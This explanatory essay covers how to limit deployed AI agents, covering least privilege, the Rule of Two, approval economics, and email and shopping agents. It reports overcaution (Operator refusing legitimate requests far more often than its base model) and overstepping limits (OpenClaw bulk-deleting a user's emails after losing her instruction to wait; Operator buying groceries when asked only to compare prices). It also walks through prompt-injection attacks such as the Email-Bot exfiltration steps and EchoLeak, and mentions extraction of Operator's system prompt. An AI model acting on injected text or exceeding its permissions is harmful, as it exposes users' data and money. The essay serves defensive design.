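# Limiting what deployed AI agents may do: least privilege, restricted autonomy and what the limits cost

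## What it means to withhold a capability from an agent

A company that receives invoices by email can have an AI agent read them. The agent extracts the supplier, amount and due date from each message, looks up the matching purchase order and writes an entry for the accounts department. The company has to decide whether the agent should stop there and leave the payment to a clerk, fill in the payment form and wait for a clerk to release the money, or make the payment itself. Organisations face the same choice when agents could send messages or change live systems, and they often withhold the final step from the agent.

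An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as a model that calls tools in a loop. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches the mailbox, queries purchase orders or submits a payment. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, ordinary software around the model runs the call and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to choose its next step.

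The weakness of this arrangement is that the invoice also reaches the model as text. If a fraudster writes in an invoice that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should pay the new account at once, the model may treat this as an instruction from the company. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can also come from text in an email, web page or file. No filter reliably removes it, partly because agents also need to let outside text change what they do when they carry out legitimate tasks. For example, Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation.

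### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard safeguard against programs that may go wrong is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". People now usually take the principle to include a time limit, so that a program has only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. For example, a program that reads invoices but never pays them doesn't need the bank password, and without the password, neither a bug nor a fraudster can make it spend money.

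Least privilege helps less when a program has good reason to hold a permission but uses it for the wrong person. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, gave the classic example, a story he called "nearly true", from the timesharing company Tymshare. Customers there ran a compiler (a program that translates source code) and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy explained that the compiler ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way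 to keep them apart.

An invoice agent that can pay is a deputy of this kind, because it holds the company's authority over the bank account and reads text that anyone with an email address can send. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, in which untrusted content leads the agent to misuse the user's authority. On this account, a valid credential does little to show that a payment is legitimate; someone with the right to authorise that particular payment must have done so.

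Hardy's solution was to replace file names with unforgeable tickets that each identified a file and permitted the compiler to write to it. The compiler would then use the customer's ticket for the customer's output and its own ticket for the statistics. (Operating-system designers call such a ticket a capability. This section uses the word as it is used in writing about AI, to mean anything a system can do.) The solution only partly carries over to agents, because a language model takes in the company's instructions and the stranger's invoice together, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that the source of an instruction is hard to establish in current agents.

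Agents also make the 1975 formula harder to apply because their "job" can change with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss faults in it. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires a different set of privileges. The system could wipe the agent's memory of the session and work out the permissions again, which is secure but discards useful context. Or it could adjust the permissions while text written by strangers is still in the agent's context, where it might influence the adjustment. An easy way to avoid this choice is to grant standing permission, which is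 access that stays in force between tasks whether or not the current one needs it.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, also objects that reviewers check permissions one account at a time, while agents combine them. For example, suppose one agent may edit supplier records and another may pay any supplier on record. Neither can pay a stranger on its own, but together they can if an injected email gets the stranger's bank details into the records. Parisel would therefore include in an agent's effective autonomy the actions of other agents it can influence through a shared resource or a message channel, once that influence passes a threshold the security team sets. He offers this as a way to screen for risky configurations and does not claim that every such chain would occur in practice.

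### Three separate ways to give an agent too much

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, calls the general fault excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the fault to one or more of three causes. Excessive functionality means the agent has functions its task does not need, such as when a connector chosen for reading documents can also delete them. Excessive permissions means the account a tool uses can do more than the tool's purpose requires. Excessive autonomy means a high-impact action goes through without an independent check.

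These vary independently. An invoice agent's connector to the accounting system might include a function for deleting suppliers. If the connector logs in with a read-only account, the agent has an unnecessary function but no excess permission, and any call to delete fails. A second agent's only tool might look up purchase orders but log in as an administrator, so a flaw in that tool could expose the whole ledger. A third agent might have only the payment function it needs and an account limited to the supplies budget, yet pay every invoice without human review. A company that audits its agents' tool lists would catch only the first of these problems.

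OWASP's list is partly a survey of opinion, so its rankings should be read with some care. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition. That edition also drew on records of real incidents. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, said that expert judgment and the incident record agree more clearly on excessive agency than on any other risk.

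### The kinds of limit, from strongest to weakest

An organisation can place a limit at several points between the model and the bank. These points differ in how many things must work correctly for the limit to hold.

The simplest way to limit an agent is to leave out the tool, which withholds the capability in the strict sense. If the invoice agent has no payment function and no credential for the bank, no wording in an invoice can make it pay, because the model has nothing to call. However, a general-purpose tool can restore the capability without anyone noticing. An agent with a command line can do anything the command line can do, which is why OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files over a shell that can also do much else. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, also warns that an update may add a write action to an approved connector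 that only reads today, and advises customers to block the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

Narrowing a tool's credential leaves the function in place but limits what the agent can do with it. A credential is the password, key or token that proves the tool's right to act. If it is read-only, the accounting system itself refuses any change. This works only if somebody configures the account properly and the receiving system checks every request. OpenAI also recommends credentials that expire soon and cover a single task and resource. Expiry matters most after something has gone wrong, because a token that another service already holds may still work after the agent is stopped.

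A cap allows an action within limits, such as paying only suppliers already on file and no more than $2,000 per payment. The payment system is the best place to enforce it, on OpenAI's principle that controls belong as close as possible to the effect they limit. But a cap checks the amount and the supplier, not the purpose of the payment. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but the renewal is still a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. An employee would have recognised the new commitment and referred it to someone more senior, while conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover the case.

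An approval step can catch that renewal, because a person must accept the proposed action before it runs. This kind of limit predates agents by decades. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the word "prescript" for a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access. Approval depends on the reviewer still paying attention at the hundredth request of the day, and on what the screen shows. OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the resource and the destination; the name of a familiar service is not enough to judge by.

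The weakest limit is an instruction. The developer writes "never make a payment" into the text that the model receives at the start and leaves the payment tool connected. This takes little effort and may work most of the time. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it is a poor guarantee because a model trained never to do something still refrains only with some probability, which depends on the input and the context. If a monitor refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% that get through. OpenAI calls instructions on their own "a weak defense".

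Only this last limit, the instruction, depends on the model's obedience. If an attacker tricks the model into ordering a payment, a missing function, a refused login, a payment threshold or a clerk can still block it. An instruction relies on the model itself to refuse, after it has read the attacker's text. From outside, an agent that asks "Shall I pay?" only because its instructions tell it to can look as if it has an approval step, but injected text can stop it from asking and so remove the check. The approval is a separate limit only if the payment tool cannot run without it.

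### The Rule of Two

A designer still needs some way to tell which agents call for the stronger limits. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) supplies a quick one. It concerns three properties that an agent may have within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent working without supervision may have at most two of the three. If a task needs all three in one session, Meta requires a person's approval or some other reliable validation. Meta describes the rule as provisional, lasting until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

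The invoice agent that makes payments has all three properties: outsiders write the invoices [A], the ledger is sensitive [B], and payments have effects outside the system [C]. Meta describes ways to remove or restrict one property of a hypothetical email assistant, and they apply easily here. The company could drop [A] by letting the agent process invoices only from trusted senders, although an attacker could still get through by hacking a supplier's mailbox. It could drop [B] by running the agent on test data, which is useful for development but not for paying real invoices. Or it could restrict [C] by having the agent prepare payments for a clerk to release. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the agent could browse the open web first, then make a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems but removes its ability to communicate.

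Meta credits a similarly named policy from the Chromium browser project and software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" as forerunners. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an agent whose tools combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of external communication could be used to steal that data. Meta widened the last property to cover any change of state, including payments and deletions.

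The wider property created a problem, which Willison raised in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). He objected that Meta's diagram marked [A] with [C] as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. He conceded that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. The objection seems right, and Meta's own list of limitations partly supports it. Meta says the rule is not enough to prevent spam, agents' ordinary mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or less serious results of prompt injection such as a misleading answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also suits some background processes badly, because a human check would disrupt them or be ineffective. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and an agent that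 satisfies it still needs scrutiny.

### How much can happen before someone decides again

The Rule of Two does not account for scale, so it classifies a payment agent with a $50 limit the same way as one with a $5 million limit. OpenAI's guide calls the missing measure the maximum completed effect, meaning the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The guide distinguishes this from the reachable surface, which is all the data, actions and destinations the agent can reach, and from the effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible once the controls are in force.

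By this definition, a cap on each payment does not limit the total on its own. If the invoice agent may pay up to $2,000 at a time, with no limit on the number of payments, its maximum completed effect is far more than $2,000. Forty forged invoices could draw $80,000 before a person makes any decision. Surapani and colleagues list limits on this kind of accumulation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Reading can also be a completed effect. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can hold back the reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and the information in them might still get out by another permitted route.

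### When an approval step pays for itself

Every limit has an efficiency cost, and the cost of an approval step is the easiest to estimate. Compared with letting the agent act alone, the step pays when

c × p × L > t × w

where c is the catch rate (the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops), p is the chance that a given action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes through, t is the time a review takes and w is the cost of that time. The left side is the average loss avoided per action. The right side is the average cost of looking.

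Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is harmful and a harmful payment loses $2,000. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on each payment and catches 90% of the harmful ones. Reviewing 1,000 payments then takes a little more than eight hours and costs $500, and it avoids expected losses of 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800. With the other figures fixed, the review costs more than it saves if harmful payments are rarer than 1 in 3,600, if the typical loss is below about $556, if each payment takes longer than 108 seconds to review, or if the reviewer catches fewer than one in four harmful payments.

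By the same figures, a stronger limit can cost more than it saves. Suppose the company withholds the payment tool and a clerk makes each payment by hand, which takes three minutes and costs $3.00. Even if that removed the whole risk, it would save only $2.00 a payment, and the clerk might fall for the forged invoice too. On these numbers, approval is better than both full autonomy and full withholding. If the loss were $50,000 instead of $2,000, withholding would save $50 a payment for the same $3.00. It would also be better than approval, which lets one harmful payment in ten through.

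The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. The catch rate of 0.9 is an assumption, and actual rates tend to fall with approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many routine requests. Measurements from permission prompts in a coding tool are a better guide than intuition. A company also cannot get p from public incident reports. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on raw incident counts alone, although practitioners rank it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so few clean exploits reach a public database. An attacker who finds wording that works will also use it again, so p can rise suddenly.

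The right side of the inequality also omits false denials (legitimate actions that a limit blocks) and waiting. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 1 good payment in 100 and each mistake costs $20 to fix, that adds about $0.20 per payment. According to OpenAI, controls that obstruct legitimate work can also push staff towards tools that the organisation governs less, an effect that such a calculation would not capture.

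The test works less well for very large or irreversible losses because it relies on averages. Suppose each payment has a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $5 million. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of these losses saves an average of 45 cents per payment but costs 50 cents, so the review fails the test. That average is of little use to a company that could not survive losing $5 million, and no company has enough payments on record to know that the chance is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 100,000. Leaked medical records present a different problem, because no later payment can make them private again. In such cases it makes more sense to start from the maximum completed effect, and to withhold the tool or cap it so that the organisation could bear the worst outcome.

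## Email assistants that draft but do not send

An email assistant with full access to a mailbox has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Strangers can write to it, it can read private correspondence, and it can send messages to anyone. One way to restrict the third is to let the assistant draft replies but leave sending to the user. For sixteen months, Anthropic's AI assistant Claude could not send mail through its Gmail connector, the software that links it to Gmail. Anthropic added sending in August 2026, and by November Claude could send some messages without asking first.

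### From reading to sending

At first Claude could only read email. Anthropic's announcement of 15 April 2025, *Claude takes research to new places*, presented the email connector as a way to search messages and gather background for a meeting or a plan. Digital Watch reported in *Claude can now read your Gmail and Docs* that Claude could not send emails or schedule events. Engadget raised a concern even about read access in *Anthropic's Claude can now read your emails*, pointing out that Anthropic had mentioned confidentiality controls for its enterprise option but had not explained how other users could keep sensitive messages from Claude.

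Drafting came next, although Anthropic's own pages are inconsistent about when. In mid-December 2025, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* still listed creating and modifying emails as unsupported, but about a week earlier *Claude for Gmail* had already offered to "compose drafts". Before August 2026, Claude saved a reply in the user's drafts folder and the user had to open Gmail and send it, according to O'Callaghan's *Claude Gmail integration*, a guide published by the email-assistant company Fyxer.

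O'Callaghan also noticed that Google's sign-in screen asked users for permission to send email, which Claude had no way to use. Google's own server for connecting AI agents to Gmail had a similar mismatch. According to Drag's *Gmail MCP Server*, in July 2026 the server requested separate permissions for reading and composing but had no tool for sending. Google's compose permission also covers sending, so a thief who stole the credential might have been able to send email even though the agent could not. In OWASP's terms, this is an excessive permission without an excessive function.

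It isn't clear who decided to withhold sending. O'Callaghan called it a design decision, because Claude could already create and change calendar events through the same family of connectors. But Google may also have influenced the decision. Powerdrill (2026) reports that the Gmail connector is now labelled "Made by Google". In June 2026, Google's *MCP Reference* listed ten tools for its Gmail server, one of which creates drafts and none of which sends email. If Claude's connector already ran on that server, Anthropic could not have offered sending through it until Google added a tool for it.

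Anthropic announced on 18 August 2026 that users could ask Claude to draft and send a reply to an email thread. In the post on X, which traeai (2026) reproduced, the company told users "You control when it needs your approval" but gave no reason for the change. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, added that Claude still sent mail only when a user asked it to, and that it asked for approval by default. The connector also gained other powers, and Anthropic's *Gmail* page now lists 24 tools, including ones that forward messages, move them to the trash and create filters.

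Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes the controls as of September. Users could set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". By default, read-only tools were set to "Always allow" and tools that write or delete were set to "Needs approval". On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, the account owner decided whether members could turn approval off.

This default lasted about ten weeks. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) saying that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. At the end of October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still said that Claude would ask for approval by default, and did not mention Auto mode. By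 late November, Anthropic had qualified that statement with the words "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send emails without asking the user unless the check flags them or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that "The check can miss risky actions." A user who wants to approve every message can choose Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the tool to "Always ask".

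A Pro customer who never opened the settings could therefore have had an assistant that could not send email in July, asked about every message in September, and sent unflagged messages on its own in November. OpenAI warned about this kind of connector update in its guide. The Gmail change was easy to miss because Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for it, and at the start of December the company's product documentation still described the connector as read-only. An administrator who relied on that documentation would have concluded that the connector had two of Meta's three properties, when it had all three.

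### What users objected to

TechRadar, in *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, collected reactions to the August announcement and found users divided. One wrote that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next", not the writing or sending. Another feared that Claude would reveal their costs, or one client's intellectual property, to someone else. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* shared these worries about ordinary mistakes but also raised the risk of an attack. Researchers had reported a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that could let rogue extensions take actions in a user's accounts, and the reviewer feared that one might prompt Claude to send mail without the user knowing.

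Digital Trends, in *Claude can now reply to and send Gmail messages on your behalf*, gave the plainest argument for keeping the limit, which is that a user can easily fix a badly worded draft but not a sent message. It also expected considerable time savings on routine replies and follow-ups. So far the objections are about possible harm. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the feature as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm was known. The entry's text is AI-generated, so its classification deserves little weight.

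Anthropic says that Auto mode allows longer autonomous work and that, in the company's tests of a coding tool, it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. That result may not carry over to email. A check can often recognise a command that would delete a database from the command itself, while an email that quotes the wrong discount to a client may look normal. To see the problem, a checker would need to know the sending company's prices and its history with that client, which the user who asked for the email often knows.

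### How an attacker could use the power to send

Meta uses a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot to explain the security problem. Email-Bot summarises new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the user a spam email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. Email-Bot reads the email in order to summarise it, so the instructions enter its context along with everything else.
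3. The instructions tell it to gather private messages from the inbox, which it already has permission to read.
4. It calls its sending tool and forwards what it found to the attacker.

The user doesn't have to make a mistake, or even open the spam. Meta also mentions a variation in which the hijacked assistant sends phishing messages to the user's friends. Those messages would be more convincing than ordinary phishing because they would come from the user's account.

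Meta gives three configurations that stop the theft, each with a different drawback for the user. In the first, Email-Bot reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The user then has to handle mail from strangers without the assistant's help. This may be acceptable for a private mailbox, but recruiters and letting agents get much of their important mail from people they have never met. The restriction also lets a stranger's text through if a trusted friend forwards it.

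The second configuration removes private data. Meta's example is a test environment, where a hijacked assistant has nothing valuable to steal. For most people this defeats the purpose of an email assistant, because it can no longer look up what they agreed with someone last month. The configuration could still suit a narrow job, such as answering emails to a public address about opening hours, with no access to anyone's mailbox. Even then, an attacker might make the assistant send spam in the company's name.

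In the third configuration, Email-Bot can read everything, but it may send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta treats these as two ways to achieve the same thing, and either would stop the theft in its example. In the phishing variation, however, a list of trusted recipients does little to protect the user's friends, because they are the people most likely to be on it. A person who reads the drafts has a chance to stop both attacks, but must be available to check every message.

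Draft-only assistants use this last arrangement, which preserves more of what users want than the other two. The user gives up only unattended sending, since the assistant can still read mail from strangers, look up old correspondence and write drafts.

Letting Claude reply without approval would leave a user exposed to Email-Bot's attacker, even if the user's tool settings blocked forwarding and required approval for new messages. A reply only reaches people already in the conversation, but that includes the attacker, who wrote the message. A safer rule would allow automatic replies only in threads where every participant is a colleague, but a user can't set that rule because the settings that Engadget describes apply to each tool, not to each recipient.

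In Auto mode, Claude has all three properties and relies on an automated check. The Rule of Two permits this if the check is a reliable means of validation, so the disagreement is about how reliable it must be. In October 2025 Meta still preferred human approval and traditional software guardrails, and said it would continue to research oversight agents. Anthropic's warning about missed actions suggests that its check isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard for a mailbox full of confidential material, though approval fatigue weakens human approval too.

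### Other ways for information to leave

Removing the sending tool stops the fourth step of the Email-Bot attack only if the assistant has no other way to get information out. This can be hard to guarantee, as EchoLeak showed. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025.

An outsider could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee a message containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions could then lead Copilot to include in its answer a web address containing internal information. The employee's software contacted the address automatically, as it would to load a picture, and the request carried the information out. The employee didn't have to open the email or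 click on a link, and Copilot didn't have to send a message.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had suffered from it. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a route existed, but not that criminals used it. It should change how designers read Meta's third property, because Copilot was only answering a question, yet the program that displayed the answer communicated with the outside world. Likewise, a draft-only assistant's answers and drafts should not cause the user's software to load content from an address that the model has composed.

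An agent that cannot send email may still be able to contact outsiders through other connectors. O'Callaghan wrote that, before August 2026, mail was the one place where a person stayed in the loop on everything that left the account. Yet Claude could already create calendar events, and an invitation to an outside guest also leaves the account. Anthropic now lists file sharing among Claude's capabilities in Google Drive. By default, these actions require approval outside Auto mode. But a company that blocks only the email tools and lets the others run without approval has not stopped its agent from communicating externally.

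### An instruction to wait that did not hold

An agent can also damage a mailbox when no attacker is involved. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost hundreds of emails to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that she ran on a computer at home. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reconstructs the incident from her posts on X.

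Yue had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

Yue attributed what happened to context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model replaces some of the earlier text with a summary. The model can no longer see anything the summary leaves out. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent still had the task of tidying the mailbox and the ability to delete messages. The test inbox couldn't have revealed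 this problem because it was too small to fill the window.

This account comes from Yue, who was not certain that it was complete. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, and said that she might have missed one. Either way, the mail system did not enforce her confirmation rule. The rule was text in the model's context, so it worked only while the text was there and the model followed it.

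Windows Central reports that the agent apologised afterwards and recorded a "hard rule" in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A rule in a stored file may survive compaction better than a remark in a conversation. But the rule is still an instruction, and the agent could still delete messages if it failed to follow it.

Yue's agent only needed to read her email to produce the suggestions she asked for. With a read-only credential, even if it had lost her instruction and tried to delete the whole inbox, the mail system would have blocked every attempt. Deleting the messages herself, or granting a second permission after reading the list, would have been a modest inconvenience. If she had also wanted the agent to delete messages, a cap of 20 per approval would have limited the loss to 20 before she had to decide again.

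Anthropic introduced compaction, which OpenClaw also uses, to Claude's chats in November 2025 so that conversations could continue past the previous length limit. A setting such as "Needs approval" is safer than a typed request because the application can store it outside the conversation, where a summary can't remove it.

### Who can turn sending on

The products also differ in how many people must agree before an assistant can send. When Claude gained the ability to send mail through Microsoft Outlook on 7 July 2026, Anthropic required an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's account management system, to consent to wider permissions. An administrator then had to enable the new tools for the organisation. Employees could not complete either step by clicking through a prompt. In Gmail, an individual subscriber can decide alone, but on company plans the owner sets the limits for everyone else.

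The Outlook procedure takes more work and may delay a useful feature by days or weeks, but it prevents an employee in a hurry from exposing the company's correspondence without anyone else noticing. The decision also stays in force when a supplier changes its product, because new tools stay off until someone turns them on.

Google now lets other companies' agents send email as well. Google's guide to the Gmail server lists sending, replying and forwarding among the actions available to applications such as Claude and its own Antigravity. The server applies the same permissions and data controls to the agent as to the user. This stops an agent from opening a mailbox that the user can't open, but it doesn't address the Email-Bot attack, in which the agent misuses the user's legitimate access.

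Some recent work has focused instead on improving drafts. In July, Google (2026) updated its AI assistant, Gemini, so that Gmail users could revise a draft by typing a request, such as adding a deadline, and undo the change. Fyxer's assistant prepares replies in Gmail and Outlook before the user asks for them, though O'Callaghan says each draft still waits for the user's review. These features reduce the work needed before sending an email but leave the sending to the user.

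### What draft-only use costs

The main drawback of not letting an assistant send email is that a person has to read and send each message. The best available figures on how much work this involves come from Fyxer, which sells email software and has an interest in making the burden look heavy. In its survey of 5,000 office workers in Britain and the United States, which O'Callaghan cites, the average respondent spent 4.3 hours a day on email and had 29 messages that needed a response. The survey doesn't separate the time people spend writing from the time they would need to check and send a finished draft, and only the latter is extra work compared with automatic sending.

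As a rough estimate, if checking and sending a draft takes 20 seconds, 29 messages take just under 10 minutes a day, or about 4% of the time respondents reported spending on email. At a minute each, they take 29 minutes, or about 11%. On these assumptions, most of the possible time saving comes from help with finding, reading and writing, which a draft-only assistant can already provide.

The same estimate shows which messages are worth checking. At $60 an hour, a 20-second check costs about 33 cents. If the user catches 90% of bad messages and each one would do $200 of damage, the check pays for itself when at least 1 draft in 540 is bad. If the damage is only $20, at least 1 in 54 must be bad. Checking is probably worthwhile for a price offer to a client but probably not for a confirmation of a meeting time.

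Automatic sending also saves less time if the drafts need editing. O'Callaghan argues that Claude's drafts tend to sound anonymous, so users spend the minutes they saved on composing making the reply sound like their own. She is promoting a product that claims to solve this problem, but her point is reasonable. Someone who has just edited a draft has already read it, and pressing "send" takes almost no extra time. Automatic sending saves the most time on drafts that the user would have accepted unchanged.

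The delay before someone reads a draft can matter more than the time spent reading it. When Claude worked only inside a conversation that the user had opened, the user was usually there to approve the result. Scheduled tasks can finish while the user is away, and since July 2026 Anthropic has let them run even when none of the user's devices is online. A draft finished at midnight then waits until morning, however good it is. For a customer who has lost access to an account, that eight-hour wait matters far more than the 20 seconds an employee spends reading the draft.

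An organisation can reduce this drawback without letting the agent send email freely. For example, it could have software send a fixed acknowledgement at night, with no text from the model or material from the mailbox, and keep the full reply as a draft. The customer would know that the company had received the request, and an employee would still read the full reply before it went out.

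## Shopping agents and the power to pay

A developer can stop a shopping agent at several points in an online purchase: comparing products, filling a basket, entering a delivery address, entering the card details and placing the order. Most limits on consumer agents concern the last two steps. A wrong purchase is often easier to put right than a sent email, because the buyer may be able to return the goods or dispute the charge. Partly for this reason, payment firms have worked on giving agents a narrow power to pay that others can check, as an alternative to withholding that power.

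### OpenAI's agents, from Operator to ChatGPT Wallet

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted the agent's possible actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Buying the wrong pair of shoes would be a nuisance, so Operator had to ask the user before completing a purchase. OpenAI considered share trading and banking transactions too risky even if the user confirmed them, and had Operator refuse them.

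Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduced instructions that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had extracted from OpenAI's Operator. They told the agent to ask the user before submitting a purchase but not before adding items to a cart. Users could keep their card number from the agent by taking over the browser to enter it, as OpenAI's staff did in the launch demonstration that Willison described. But if a shop has the customer's card on file, an agent logged in to the customer's account can place an order without this handover.

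Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email, and it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe, and included a wrong item in a food delivery order. With the safeguards, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 test tasks. It also refused 94% of high-risk tasks such as banking. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. This seems optimistic, because the 92% measures how often the agent asked for confirmation, not how often users noticed a mistake when asked.

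OpenAI's caution also led Operator to refuse requests unnecessarily. On the company's standard test, Operator avoided such refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on.

In February 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, Operator made a purchase through the grocery service Instacart for a user who had asked it only to compare prices. Nothing outside the model enforced the rule that it ask before buying, so the purchase went through when it didn't ask. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised better safeguards.

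Later versions did better on purchases. After a model update in May 2025, OpenAI reported that Operator asked the user before every financial transaction in its test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported the same result in July for ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with a research tool. OpenAI barred the new agent from gambling and from buying regulated goods. It also kept Watch Mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user stops watching. But ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, down from 98% for the last version of Operator.

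OpenAI then tried selling inside ChatGPT through a feature called Instant Checkout. Quartz (2026) reports that few merchants joined, partly because OpenAI charged a 4% fee on each sale, and that OpenAI discontinued the feature in March 2026.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a different approach on 13 November. The wallet works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and is initially available only to some Pro subscribers in the United States. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes how a purchase works. The user first saves a card in the wallet. Before each purchase, the user sees the item, its price and the card to be charged, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay.

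Unlike Operator, the agent can complete a payment without the user taking over the browser to type in a card number. But the wallet's approval step no longer depends on the model's behaviour, because an agent that fails to ask for approval gets no token. An agent might still get around this step if it is logged in to a shop that already has a card on file. OpenAI has also given ChatGPT more financial information to read. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), some users have been able to connect their financial accounts and ask questions about their money since May 2026.

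### Anthropic's browser agent and Meta's Muse

Anthropic's limits on Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, are harder to follow. During the pilot, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, Anthropic blocked financial services sites and required users to confirm purchases. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed purchases, financial transactions and handling credit card data among the things Claude could not do, whatever permission the user gave. In September, an Anthropic troubleshooting page still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites Claude blocked by default.

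In November, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* named only adult and pirated content as blocked categories, and said that Claude asks for permission before it opens a financial site. This looks like a real relaxation. It is less clear whether Claude may now buy things. The page prohibits share trading but not purchases, and it tells users that they are responsible for purchases Claude makes. That warning suggests that purchases are allowed, although it may just be standard legal wording.

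Anthropic has some grounds for loosening the limits. In the pilot, its safeguards reduced the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, and by November it reported a rate below 0.08% in internal testing. The 11.2% and 0.08% figures may not come from the same set of attacks, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much safer the agent has become. Anthropic still strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts.

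Meta's personal agent, Muse, works more like OpenAI's wallet in that it requires a security check for each purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that Muse has more than 10 million users, so this kind of approval is already available to far more people than OpenAI's limited launch reaches.

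### One purchase through the Agent Payments Protocol

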